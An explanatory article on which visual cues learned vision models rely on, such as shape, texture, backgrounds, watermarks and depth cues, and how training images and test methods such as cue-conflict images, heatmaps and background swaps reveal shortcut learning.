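# Which visual cues learned vision models rely on, and how training images shape them

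## Visual cues, shortcuts and training images

A visual cue is a property of an image that carries information about the scene, such as what an object is, how far away it is or which way a surface tilts. The term comes from the psychology of perception, where researchers have long studied which cues people use to recognise things and judge distances. A similar question arises for learned vision models, which are programs that learn by adjusting millions of internal numbers until their answers fit a large collection of example images. Nobody specifies in advance which cues a model should use. Any property of the images that helps it reach right answers during training may also affect its answers later.

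A model could identify a cow in a photograph from its outline alone, and perhaps from a patch of hide, the black-and-white colouring, or a single part such as a horn or an udder. It could also use the grass and fence around the animal, because an animal photographed in a pasture is far more often a cow than a cat. If every cow picture in a collection came from one agency's website, the agency's watermark would indicate a cow as well as the horns do. Because a single photograph can contain all of these cues, a correct answer gives almost no evidence of which ones the model used.

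In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another waterside picture, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". These examples suggest that the missing grass caused the failures, but they are a few pictures picked to make a point, with different cows in different poses, so a controlled test is needed to settle the question.

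### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training images but fails under conditions in which the model is meant to work. Grass is the standard example. The current use of the term comes from a review by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The review applied it to a set of failures that researchers had described under separate names, including dataset bias, learning under covariate shift (where the inputs change between training and use) and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

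In their toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the positions no longer matched the categories, because it had learned to tell the shapes apart by their position.

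At least three rules would have worked on those training pictures. A network could classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training set favours the rule people intend, and all three rules would also pass a held-out test from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues therefore sort decision rules by which images they work on. Some rules fail even on the training images. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new ones of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only on images that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works.

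A benchmark whose test images resemble the training images can thus hide a shortcut. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew handwritten digits so that each digit always had its own texture, then trained simple classifiers on the outputs of ten fixed image-processing networks and baselines. Average accuracy was 98.7% on new digits with matching textures and 0.5% on digits drawn in another digit's texture.

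Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the model's intended use. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. If the detector had been meant only for the original hospitals, the token would have continued to predict the diagnosis.

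"Spurious" is a near-synonym of "shortcut" and is used just as often. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat the two words as largely interchangeable, but note that "spurious" tends to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to cues that a model picks up easily. In their experiments, models can rely on a cue that is easier to extract over one that is more reliable, which partly explains why training favours some cues over others. More data of the same kind does not reliably help, because cows do mostly stand on grass, and a larger sample of cow photographs will contain the same link between the two.

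### Four claims about a cue

The claim that a model "uses texture" can mean four different things, and much of the disagreement in this field arises because people test one and report another.

Cue preference is which of two cues a model follows when they point to different answers. Researchers usually measure it by counting the model's answers on cue-conflict images, such as a cow's outline filled with sheep's fleece. Cue sensitivity is how well a model recognises the right answer from one cue alone. Cue reliance is how much performance a model loses when one cue is removed and the others stay. A cue is encoded if someone can recover it from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes between image and answer, whether or not the answer depends on that cue. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations.

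All four can differ within a single model. For example, a classifier that distinguishes ten farm animals might label 96% of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Outline | Hide or fleece | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: answers that follow this cue when outline and hide conflict | 18% | 54% | – |
| Sensitivity: correct answers from this cue alone | 75% | 70% | 10% |
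| Reliance: accuracy after removing this cue (96% before) | 78% | 94% | 96% |
| Encoding: accuracy of a probe for this cue | 98% | 97% | 99% |

On its own, the conflict test suggests that the model relies mainly on texture. Its shape bias, the share of outline answers among those that match either cue, is 18 / (18 + 54), or 25%. The removal test suggests the reverse, since removing the outline lowers the score by 18 points and blurring the hide lowers it by only 2. Both results are correct. An ordinary photograph with the hide blurred still shows the outline, which is enough for the model. In the conflict images, the model follows the hide more often, perhaps because whoever made them spread it across the whole frame. The two cues are almost level in the sensitivity row. A probe can tell grass from straw nearly every time, yet removing the ground changes nothing, and the model only guesses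 when shown the ground alone.

Real studies disagree in much the same way. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a model may follow a cue in conflict images because the cue is conspicuous there, yet depend on a different cue in ordinary pictures. They measure reliance by suppressing one cue at a time. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, accept the distinction but object to comparing the resulting losses in accuracy, because each loss also reflects how much information the edit destroyed. In the invented table, scrambling the outline may have damaged the picture more than blurring the hide did. This objection is serious, so a reliance figure needs a description of the edit beside it.

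Preference scores such as shape bias can also hide how well a model recognises shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right with one that gets 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, though the weaker model recognises hardly anything. A model's score can even rise because it has become worse at texture, with no improvement at shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) likewise treats shape bias as a measure of preference that is not enough on its own to show that a model represents shape well.

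Which claim matters depends on the decision. Predicting whether a cow detector will still work when snow covers the pasture requires knowing how much it relies on grass. If cows appear against a misleading background, the detector's preference between cues is more relevant. An engineer who plans to keep a model's activations and train a new classifier on them should care about what the activations encode, because the new classifier may use cues that the old one did not.

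It also matters how a study defines "shape" and "texture", because two studies with different definitions can report opposite results for the same model without either being mistaken. Kim and colleagues define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, including both the silhouette and distinctive parts. Burgert and colleagues also count fine surface detail as texture. A brand burnt into a cow's flank would therefore be local shape under Kim and colleagues' definition but arguably texture under Burgert and colleagues'.

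### The models

A convolutional network passes small learned filters over the image, so each filter responds to its pattern wherever the pattern appears. ResNet-50 is the usual example. The vision transformer described by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, so the representation of each patch can include information from all the others.

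A network's architecture can make some cues harder to use. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, unlike the fully connected one they trained, could not have learned to tell stars from moons by their position. The depth estimators discussed below show that this protection is weaker than the remark suggests.

Other names describe what a model learned from or what it outputs. CLIP is an image-text model that learned from pictures paired with captions and classifies an image by comparing it with candidate descriptions. DINOv2 is a self-supervised encoder. It learned from images without labels or captions, and it turns an image into activations for other programs to use. Its successor, *DINOv3* (2025), applies the same approach with models and training sets about ten times larger. These categories overlap, since CLIP and DINOv2 are commonly built as vision transformers. A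 difference between DINOv2 and ResNet-50 may come from the architecture, the training method or the training images.

A depth estimator predicts a distance for every pixel of a single image. MonoDepth is an early example and Depth Anything V2 is a more recent one. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and responds in text. It typically consists of an image encoder joined to a language model. Some papers also call CLIP a VLM, although it does not generate text.

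### Pictorial depth cues

A single photograph lacks the evidence that two eyes or a moving head provide. What remains are the pictorial depth cues, and van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, take a list of eight from research on human vision:

- Height in the frame: among objects resting on level ground, the farther ones appear higher up, closer to the horizon.
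- Apparent size: an object covers less of the image the farther away it is.
- Occlusion: an object that partly hides another is nearer, by an unknown amount.
- Linear perspective: parallel lines, such as the edges of a road, converge with distance.
- Texture gradient: a surface pattern looks finer and denser as the surface recedes.
- Shading: surfaces that face the light look brighter, which mostly reveals relief within one surface.
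- Focus blur: things in front of or behind the plane of focus lose sharpness.
- Aerial perspective: over kilometres, objects lose contrast and turn bluish.

A model need not use all of these cues, or weigh them as people do. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street scenes, varying size and vertical position separately, and found that MonoDepth's distance estimate changed with a car's vertical position in the image but not with its size. MonoDepth is a convolutional network, so such networks can evidently use position.

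*DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) uses probes to test six cues: elevation (meaning height in the frame), light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture gradient. The light-and-shadow task involves matching cast shadows to objects and does not test surface shading. The paper also describes how well a model "understands" a cue. More strictly, the probes measure encoding, and the MonoDepth experiment measures something closer to preference.

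### Kinds of training image

Web images are photographs and graphics collected from the internet, chosen and often edited by the people who posted them. ImageNet, the labelled collection used to train most of the classifiers in this literature, is made up of web images. Beery and colleagues point out that human photographers favour well-lit, well-focused pictures with the subject in the centre, so a model trained on such pictures gets few examples of, say, a cow half out of frame at dusk.

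Head-mounted cameras, camera traps triggered by heat or motion, and cameras fixed to cars all record scenes without a photographer choosing each shot. Their images still have regularities. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes from one picture to the next. Van Dijk and de Croon tested MonoDepth on the KITTI driving recordings, which come from a camera mounted rigidly on a car above mostly flat road. Under those conditions, an object's vertical position in the frame is an excellent guide to its distance.

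Synthetic images are either rendered or generated. Graphics software computes rendered images from a 3D scene, so the true distance of every point is available and the experimenter can set each cue by hand. Danier and colleagues rendered textured planes for their texture-gradient task, then flipped pictures at random because otherwise the higher of two regions would always have been farther away. Generated images have no measured scene behind them. They come from a model such as Stable Diffusion, which itself learned from earlier pictures, largely from the web.

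Researchers often call any photograph a "natural image", which hides these differences. Hermann and colleagues count ImageNet among natural image datasets. Park and colleagues call a benchmark of small photographs overlaid with artificial textures "natural-image-based". Beery and colleagues use "natural world datasets" for collections of animal and plant pictures. Claims about what models learn from natural images are hard to assess without knowing who or what pointed the camera.

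### The order of work

An investigation starts by listing candidate cues, and the main risk is failing to think of the right one. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, which puzzled the experimenters because rats see colour poorly. It turned out that the rats were smelling the paint. For a cow classifier, the candidates might include the hide, the grass, the fence and the watermark. One simple check is to cut the animals out of the pictures and see whether a model trained on what is left still does better than guessing. If it does, the data contain a shortcut, though a given model may not use it.

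The next step is to change the image and see whether the model's answer changes, for example by pasting the cow onto sand, putting a cat on the grass, or blurring the cow's hide. Geirhos and colleagues recommend test images that differ clearly from the training set but still have a well-defined right answer. They also adapt a rule from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. Probing the model's activations comes after these tests, because a probe can detect grass in the activations even if grass doesn't affect the answer.

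Then the investigator traces the cue to the training images by counting how many of the cows stand on grass and how many of the other animals do. From these counts, the investigator can predict that the model should depend less on grass if the training images include more cows in barns and on beaches, or more cats in fields. Finally, the investigator changes the images, retrains the model and repeats all the tests, including those for cues that looked harmless before, because a model that no longer relies on grass may now rely on another cue, such as fences.

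## Finding backgrounds, watermarks and other accidental cues

Some accidental cues are hard to guess in advance, such as a copyright tag in pictures of horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, have such a tag near the bottom, often in the left corner. Researchers worked with the collection for almost a decade before anyone noticed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found the tag by examining a classifier's heatmaps, as they describe in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*.

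This kind of search only finds candidate cues. Researchers still have to confirm that the model relies on each one by editing it in the image while changing as little else as possible.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to one of the model's scores. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a score, such as the one for "horse", and works backwards through the network. At each unit, it divides the unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit holds 6 points and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. This continues down to the pixels, whose shares add up to the original score.

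The team compared a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local edge patterns over fixed areas of the image. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks the horse pictures above the rest) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. The network's heatmap lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest on the tag.

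They then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they show that adding or removing the tag could change the classifier's answer. The classifier also recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

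A sensitivity map, another kind of heatmap, marks the pixels where a small change would alter the score most. On a network that plays the video game Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues' relevance maps highlighted the ball, while the sensitivity maps were brightest around it, where moving the ball would have made the most difference. A class activation map adds up the grids of activations in a convolutional layer, weighting each by its contribution to the class.

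Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, used class activation maps to compare a network trained on 100 equally common categories with one trained on a version of the same data in which some categories were rare. The two networks' maps agreed closely on common categories and much less on rare ones. In one example, the map for a speedboat had shifted onto the sea. Wan and colleagues interpret such shifts as a sign of shortcuts. This is a good reason to test whether the network uses the sea as a cue, but a network trained on few speedboats may also produce poor maps because it recognises speedboats poorly.

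### What heatmaps leave out

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's answer, but several cues can occupy the same part. If the map highlights a cow's flank, the model may be responding to the black-and-white colouring, the texture of the hair or the curve of the belly. The map can't separate these cues because the same pixels carry all three. To tell them apart, the investigator has to recolour the flank, blur it or change its outline, and compare the model's answers.

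The absence of a cue can also affect a model's answer. Suppose a model recognises a dipper, a small river bird, partly by the stream around it. If the dipper is pictured on a lawn, the model may misclassify it as another small brown bird, and the heatmap for that wrong answer may well highlight the bird's body. The heatmap cannot show that the missing stream mattered, because the picture has no stream pixels to highlight.

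### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

People cannot carefully inspect the heatmaps for a whole collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues sort them by computer. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, shrinks all the heatmaps for a class to the same size and groups those with similar patterns. A large gap between successive eigenvalues, which are numbers computed during the grouping, indicates how many distinct groups there are. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

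The method found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, which appears in different places in portrait and landscape images.

It also found a cue in the convolutional network, which had seemed sound. The network takes square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. Around aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue margin, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The team had missed this when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, perhaps because a bright strip of sky beside an aeroplane looks like ordinary background.

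A simpler screen is to divide the average relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it, then rank the classes by this ratio. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' comparison, the convolutional network had low ratios for most classes but high ones for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together. For these classes, a high ratio may mean only that the network uses the table to find the chair.

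Quite different models also respond to the horse tag. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a detector to treat ImageNet pictures as normal and horse pictures as anomalous. Its heatmaps highlighted the tag, along with bars, grids and fences. The detector had no way to separate these incidental features from those of the horse itself.

### Reading the features behind a class

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a model's internal features, whereas heatmaps start from images. It identifies which features the model uses to recognize each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

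They took the activations just before the network's final scores and multiplied each by its weight for a given class. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these weighted activations varied across the class's training images. For hummingbirds, one direction corresponded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images. For each of ten directions per class, a person looked at the five highest-scoring training images, with heatmaps, and a synthetic image made by starting from plain grey and adjusting the pixels to raise the score on that direction. If the synthetic image showed a feeder but no bird, this suggested that the feeder was an accidental cue.

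The synthetic pictures only work with a network trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to its input, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. After a second person's check, 322 suspect features remained across 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested the suspected cues by collecting real photographs that showed the cue without the object. Real photographs avoid the cut edges and filled-in holes of edited ones. Several ImageNet models labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They even labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

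The team built Spurious ImageNet from these pictures, with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. The score is the probability that a model rates a picture of the class above a picture with only the feature, so a perfect model scores 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The adversarially trained network scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained only on the usual 1,000 classes. A version first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which has separate classes for things such as bird feeders, scored 0.910. These scores are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a feeder causes a mistake in ordinary use, because the team kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already got it wrong.

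A suspected accidental cue found in one model is worth testing in others. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy models lose in each class on images without the usual accidental cues. These losses had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This is consistent with much of the problem coming from the training images, though models may still differ considerably.

*From What to How* (2025) applied a similar search to CLIP, automatically flagging internal components that contributed more than expected to confident answers. People then inspected the flagged concepts and found over 220 failure cases. Some came from accidental visual cues like those above. Others, which a search confined to backgrounds would have missed, came from words printed in the image or from labels with two meanings, such as "crane".

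### Swapping the background

Backgrounds are worth testing separately because almost every photograph has one. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard protocol, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and makes seven altered versions of each picture.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Covered by a black box | Original |
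| Only-BG-T | Covered by repeated strips of background | Original |
| No-FG | Blacked out along its outline | Original |
| Only-FG | Original | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Original | From another picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Original | From a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Original | From the next class in a fixed order |

Networks trained on the background-only pictures got about 40–50% right, compared with 11% for guessing. To test whether a normally trained model uses this evidence, Xiao and colleagues measure the background gap, which is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions have cut-out edges and an unfamiliar background, but the background fits the object only in Mixed-Same.

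The choice of baseline affects how much a model appears to depend on background. One ImageNet-trained model scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Another model, trained only on the nine broad classes, scored 96.3%, 89.9% and 75.6%. The two models' accuracy fell by similar amounts from the original pictures to Mixed-Rand, 19.9 and 20.7 points, but their background gaps, measured from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, were 6.0 and 14.3 points. Most of the first model's loss came from the cutting and pasting, or from losing the original background.

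Across all models tested, the gap was 6–14 points for those trained on full ImageNet and 13–22 points for those trained on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues tried training with finer classes and with more images, but neither explained much of the difference.

For 87.5% of objects, the team could also find a background that made a model answer with the background's class. That is a worst case over many backgrounds, and even the most effective insect backgrounds made a model label at most 52% of other objects as insects. The study also reports that about 35% of pictures need their background for a correct answer, meaning that the model gets the original right and the Mixed-Rand version wrong. That figure is probably too high, because some of those errors may come from a misleading new background or a poor cut-out.

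Covering an object can also leave clues about what it was. A black box still shows the object's size, and a model trained only on cut-out objects classified about 23% of background-only images correctly, roughly twice the rate of guessing. A hole cut along the outline still shows the object's shape. Xiao and colleagues also avoided learned fill-in tools, because such a tool might fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

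A plain background is itself unusual, so testing objects on only one colour is a weak control. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places each object on black, on white and on random noise with a photograph-like mix of coarse and fine variation. If a model fails only on black, the colour is probably the cause.

Another option is to leave the background in place and add noise to it. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) did this with a background feature of loggerhead turtles. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1%, and CLIP's from 84.6% to 30.8%. Losses this large strongly suggest that the models rely on the background. But noise can also harm recognition in general, so the experimenter should add the same amount elsewhere in the picture and compare the results.

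### CounterAnimal

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal from unedited photographs, which avoid the somewhat odd look of pasted pictures. They downloaded 300–800 recent pictures of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. After removing poor pictures, they labelled the backgrounds by hand, using categories such as snow, grass and water. They then ran one CLIP model and kept the animals whose accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. Each animal's photographs with the highest-accuracy background went into the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background went into the "hard" group. The final test covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

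The model used for this selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Over the whole set, its accuracy was 67.1% on the easy group and 37.0% on the hard group, a drop of 30.2 points. Selecting the groups by this model's own errors inflates its drop, because chance differences between the groups count towards it. The results from the other 20 CLIP models are therefore more informative. All 20 also did worse on the hard group, by 9.4 to 24.2 points.

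Larger models generally lost less. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a very large web collection, ViT-B/16 lost 20.0 points and the much larger ViT-bigG/14 lost 10.6. Adding more training images alone made little difference, but selecting them more carefully seemed to help.

Wang and colleagues also report that ImageNet-trained models are more robust than CLIP models on CounterAnimal. This comparison is weaker because they built CounterAnimal around CLIP's failures, which biases the test against CLIP. They argue that older test sets favor CLIP because those sets were built around the failures of ImageNet models.

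A more serious problem is that the two groups differ in more than background. A vulture against the sky is usually flying, while one in a tree has its wings folded. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object with a mask before classifying it. For two strong CLIP models, the gap between groups stayed at about 10% and 6% with or without OCCAM, so background cannot be the whole explanation, at least for those models.

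*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reaches a similar view with a different method. Its heatmap method groups the patches of an image, blocks CLIP from using one group at a time, and records how much the match between image and label falls. The CLIP model tested misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the paper puts background-driven errors at only 6.23% for the easy group and 7.26% for the hard. Most mistakes were between lookalikes, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah. Some correct answers also rested on the background, so accuracy alone can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate how much a model relies on it.

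Agarwal and colleagues' figures probably understate the role of background, because the heatmaps explain only the answer the model gave. A model might mistake a jaguar for a cheetah because the jaguar's usual background is missing, but the heatmap for that answer would highlight the animal. Their editing experiment suggests that background matters. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of scene, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, though some classes hardly changed and others lost more than 50 points. Part of that fall may come from the editing itself, as it did with Xiao and colleagues' cut-outs, because the edited images were compared with the original photographs.

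### More recent models

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) tested newer models on Waterbirds, a set of land and water birds pasted onto land or water scenes. Qwen3-VL, a VLM, had an accuracy of 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, although it was instructed to ignore the background. SAM 3, a model built to outline objects, scored 64.1% overall and 38.0% on its worst combination, and CLIP scored 60.0% and 31.5%.

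A score well below 50% on a two-way choice means that something is biasing the model toward the wrong answer. Background is the obvious candidate, but a model that favors the label "landbird" would also do badly on waterbirds in any scene. Comparing all four combinations of bird and background helps distinguish these explanations. If background is responsible, accuracy should be lower for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

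### A mark from the hospital

A pooled test score can hide a model's reliance on an accidental cue. For example, the pneumonia detector described by Geirhos and colleagues recognised hospitals partly by a metal token in the scan.

In an invented example, two hospitals each provide 1,000 scans, and 30% of patients have pneumonia at the first hospital and 2% at the second. A detector that scores scans only by hospital, giving those from the first a higher score, will rank a sick patient above a healthy one 76% of the time, counting ties as half. That looks like a modest but real ability to detect pneumonia. Within either hospital, the figure is 50%, the same as guessing.

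The easiest check is therefore to score each hospital separately. If accuracy drops sharply, the token can be covered in some scans and pasted into others, as with the horse tag. A change in the answers would confirm that the detector uses the token. If the answers stay the same, the detector may still be relying on exposure, cropping or traces of the scanner, which could identify the hospital just as well. Testing on scans from a new hospital can reveal reliance on any of these cues, but not which one the detector uses.

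### Useful context and shortcuts

Backgrounds are often good evidence of what an object is. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use them too, and that a blurred or distorted object may be impossible to recognise without its surroundings.

Neuhaus and colleagues offer a workable distinction between correlated, spurious and harmful features. A bird feeder is a correlated feature of hummingbird pictures because the two often appear together, although a feeder can also hang empty. It becomes spurious when the classifier treats it as evidence of a hummingbird, and harmful only if the feeder alone is enough to produce the answer "hummingbird". By this standard, a feeder is not harmful if it only makes the classifier somewhat surer of a hummingbird that is visible beside it.

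Accidental cues can cause two kinds of error, and an ordinary test set may reveal only one of them. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains but are more common in the fireboat pictures, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats, which lowers accuracy on the fountain class. Classifiers can also label an empty feeder as a hummingbird, but this may not lower accuracy on a test set where feeders appear with hummingbirds.

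To check how a model uses backgrounds, it helps to test whether a fitting background improves its answers when the object is blurred or partly hidden, and whether an unfitting one leaves its answers unchanged when the object is clear. A model can do well on both tests. Among the ImageNet models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones were generally better at classifying backgrounds alone and also less easily misled by the wrong background. Training on random backgrounds made a model nearly ignore backgrounds, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

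As with the hospital token, the intended use matters. A camera fixed on a garden feeder records the feeder in every frame, so a classifier that mistakes an empty feeder for a hummingbird is useless there.

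## Setting shape against texture in one image

Researchers can test how much a model relies on the background by pasting the object onto a different one. Shape and texture are harder to separate because they occupy the same pixels, so researchers use cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the set of images that most later studies use. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant.

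In tests that showed one cue at a time, four networks trained on ImageNet did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on line drawings. The networks may have depended on texture, but they may also have done badly because these pictures look so unlike the photographs they were trained on. Conflict images look more like photographs, which weakens the second explanation.

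### Making and showing the images

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. They added 48 texture pictures, three per category. For an animal, the texture picture is usually a patch of skin or fur that fills the frame. A bottle has no such surface, so its texture picture shows many bottles side by side. This fits their definition of texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, although each bottle still has a shape. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

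Style transfer then combines an object picture with a texture picture, using a trained network to describe both. The object picture is described by the network's activations at each position, which record what is where. For the texture picture, the description includes only how strongly different activations occur together, ignoring position. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it matches both descriptions as closely as possible. The result keeps the cat's layout but has elephant skin across the whole frame, including the area that used to be white.

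The 16 object categories and 16 texture categories give 256 combinations. With five images for each, the set has 1,280 images. In 80 of them, shape and texture come from the same category, so the analysis uses only the other 1,200.

Ten people saw the images one at a time, each for a fraction of a second (the paper gives both 200 and 300 milliseconds). A noise pattern followed each image to limit the brain's further processing after the first glance and make the comparison with the networks fairer. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right answer and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

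Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. The group told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly as the first group had, and a large share of the answers still matched the shape when people were told to ignore it.

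### Calculating shape bias

The formula is:

Shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

It leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, and there can be many. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, repeated the test on ResNet-50 and also reported cue accuracy, the share of images on which the answer matched one of the two cues. It was 67.33%, or 808 of the 1,200 images. Their shape bias of 22.3% means that about 180 of those answers followed the shape and 628 the texture:

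180 / (180 + 628) = 22.3%

ResNet-50 gave the shape answer on 15% of all 1,200 images, the texture answer on 52%, and an answer that matched neither cue on the other 392 images (33%).

A program that picked one of the 16 categories at random would match the shape on about 75 images and the texture on another 75, so its shape bias would be 50%. A score near 50% can therefore come from a model that weighs shape and texture equally or from one that recognises almost nothing. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) includes a model of the second kind. Its classification layer was untrained, and its preference for shape or texture varied erratically from category to category.

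### Scores by model family

In 2024, Gavrikov and colleagues tested all the models below on the same images. The last three columns are rounded values calculated from their figures for shape bias and cue accuracy.

| Model | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22.3% | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| ViT-B/16, trained first on ImageNet-21k | 45.4% | 29% | 35% | 36% |
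| CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder | 19.7% | 15% | 62% | 22% |
| CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder | 61.5% | 53% | 33% | 13% |
| The same CLIP encoder, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 32.1% | 27% | 56% | 17% |
| GPT-4V preview (VLM) | 47.9% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 (VLM) | 68.3% | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B (VLM) | 73.8% | 53% | 19% | 28% |

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 had about twice the shape bias of ResNet-50, but it was also trained on more images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Training on captions did not raise shape bias by itself. CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scored slightly lower than the ordinary ResNet-50, while CLIP with a transformer encoder scored about three times as high.

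The effect of fine-tuning is clearer because the encoder's architecture stayed the same. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet roughly halved its shape bias and raised its texture answers from 33% to 56% of all images, although its cue accuracy changed little. Geirhos and colleagues found much the same preference for texture in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a larger collection of photographs, so the preference isn't specific to ImageNet.

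Model size had no consistent effect on shape bias. In 2024, EVA02-CLIP-E/14+, an image-text model with 5 billion parameters, had a shape bias of 65.6%, while a related model with 8 billion parameters had a lower shape bias, 58.3%, but higher cue accuracy.

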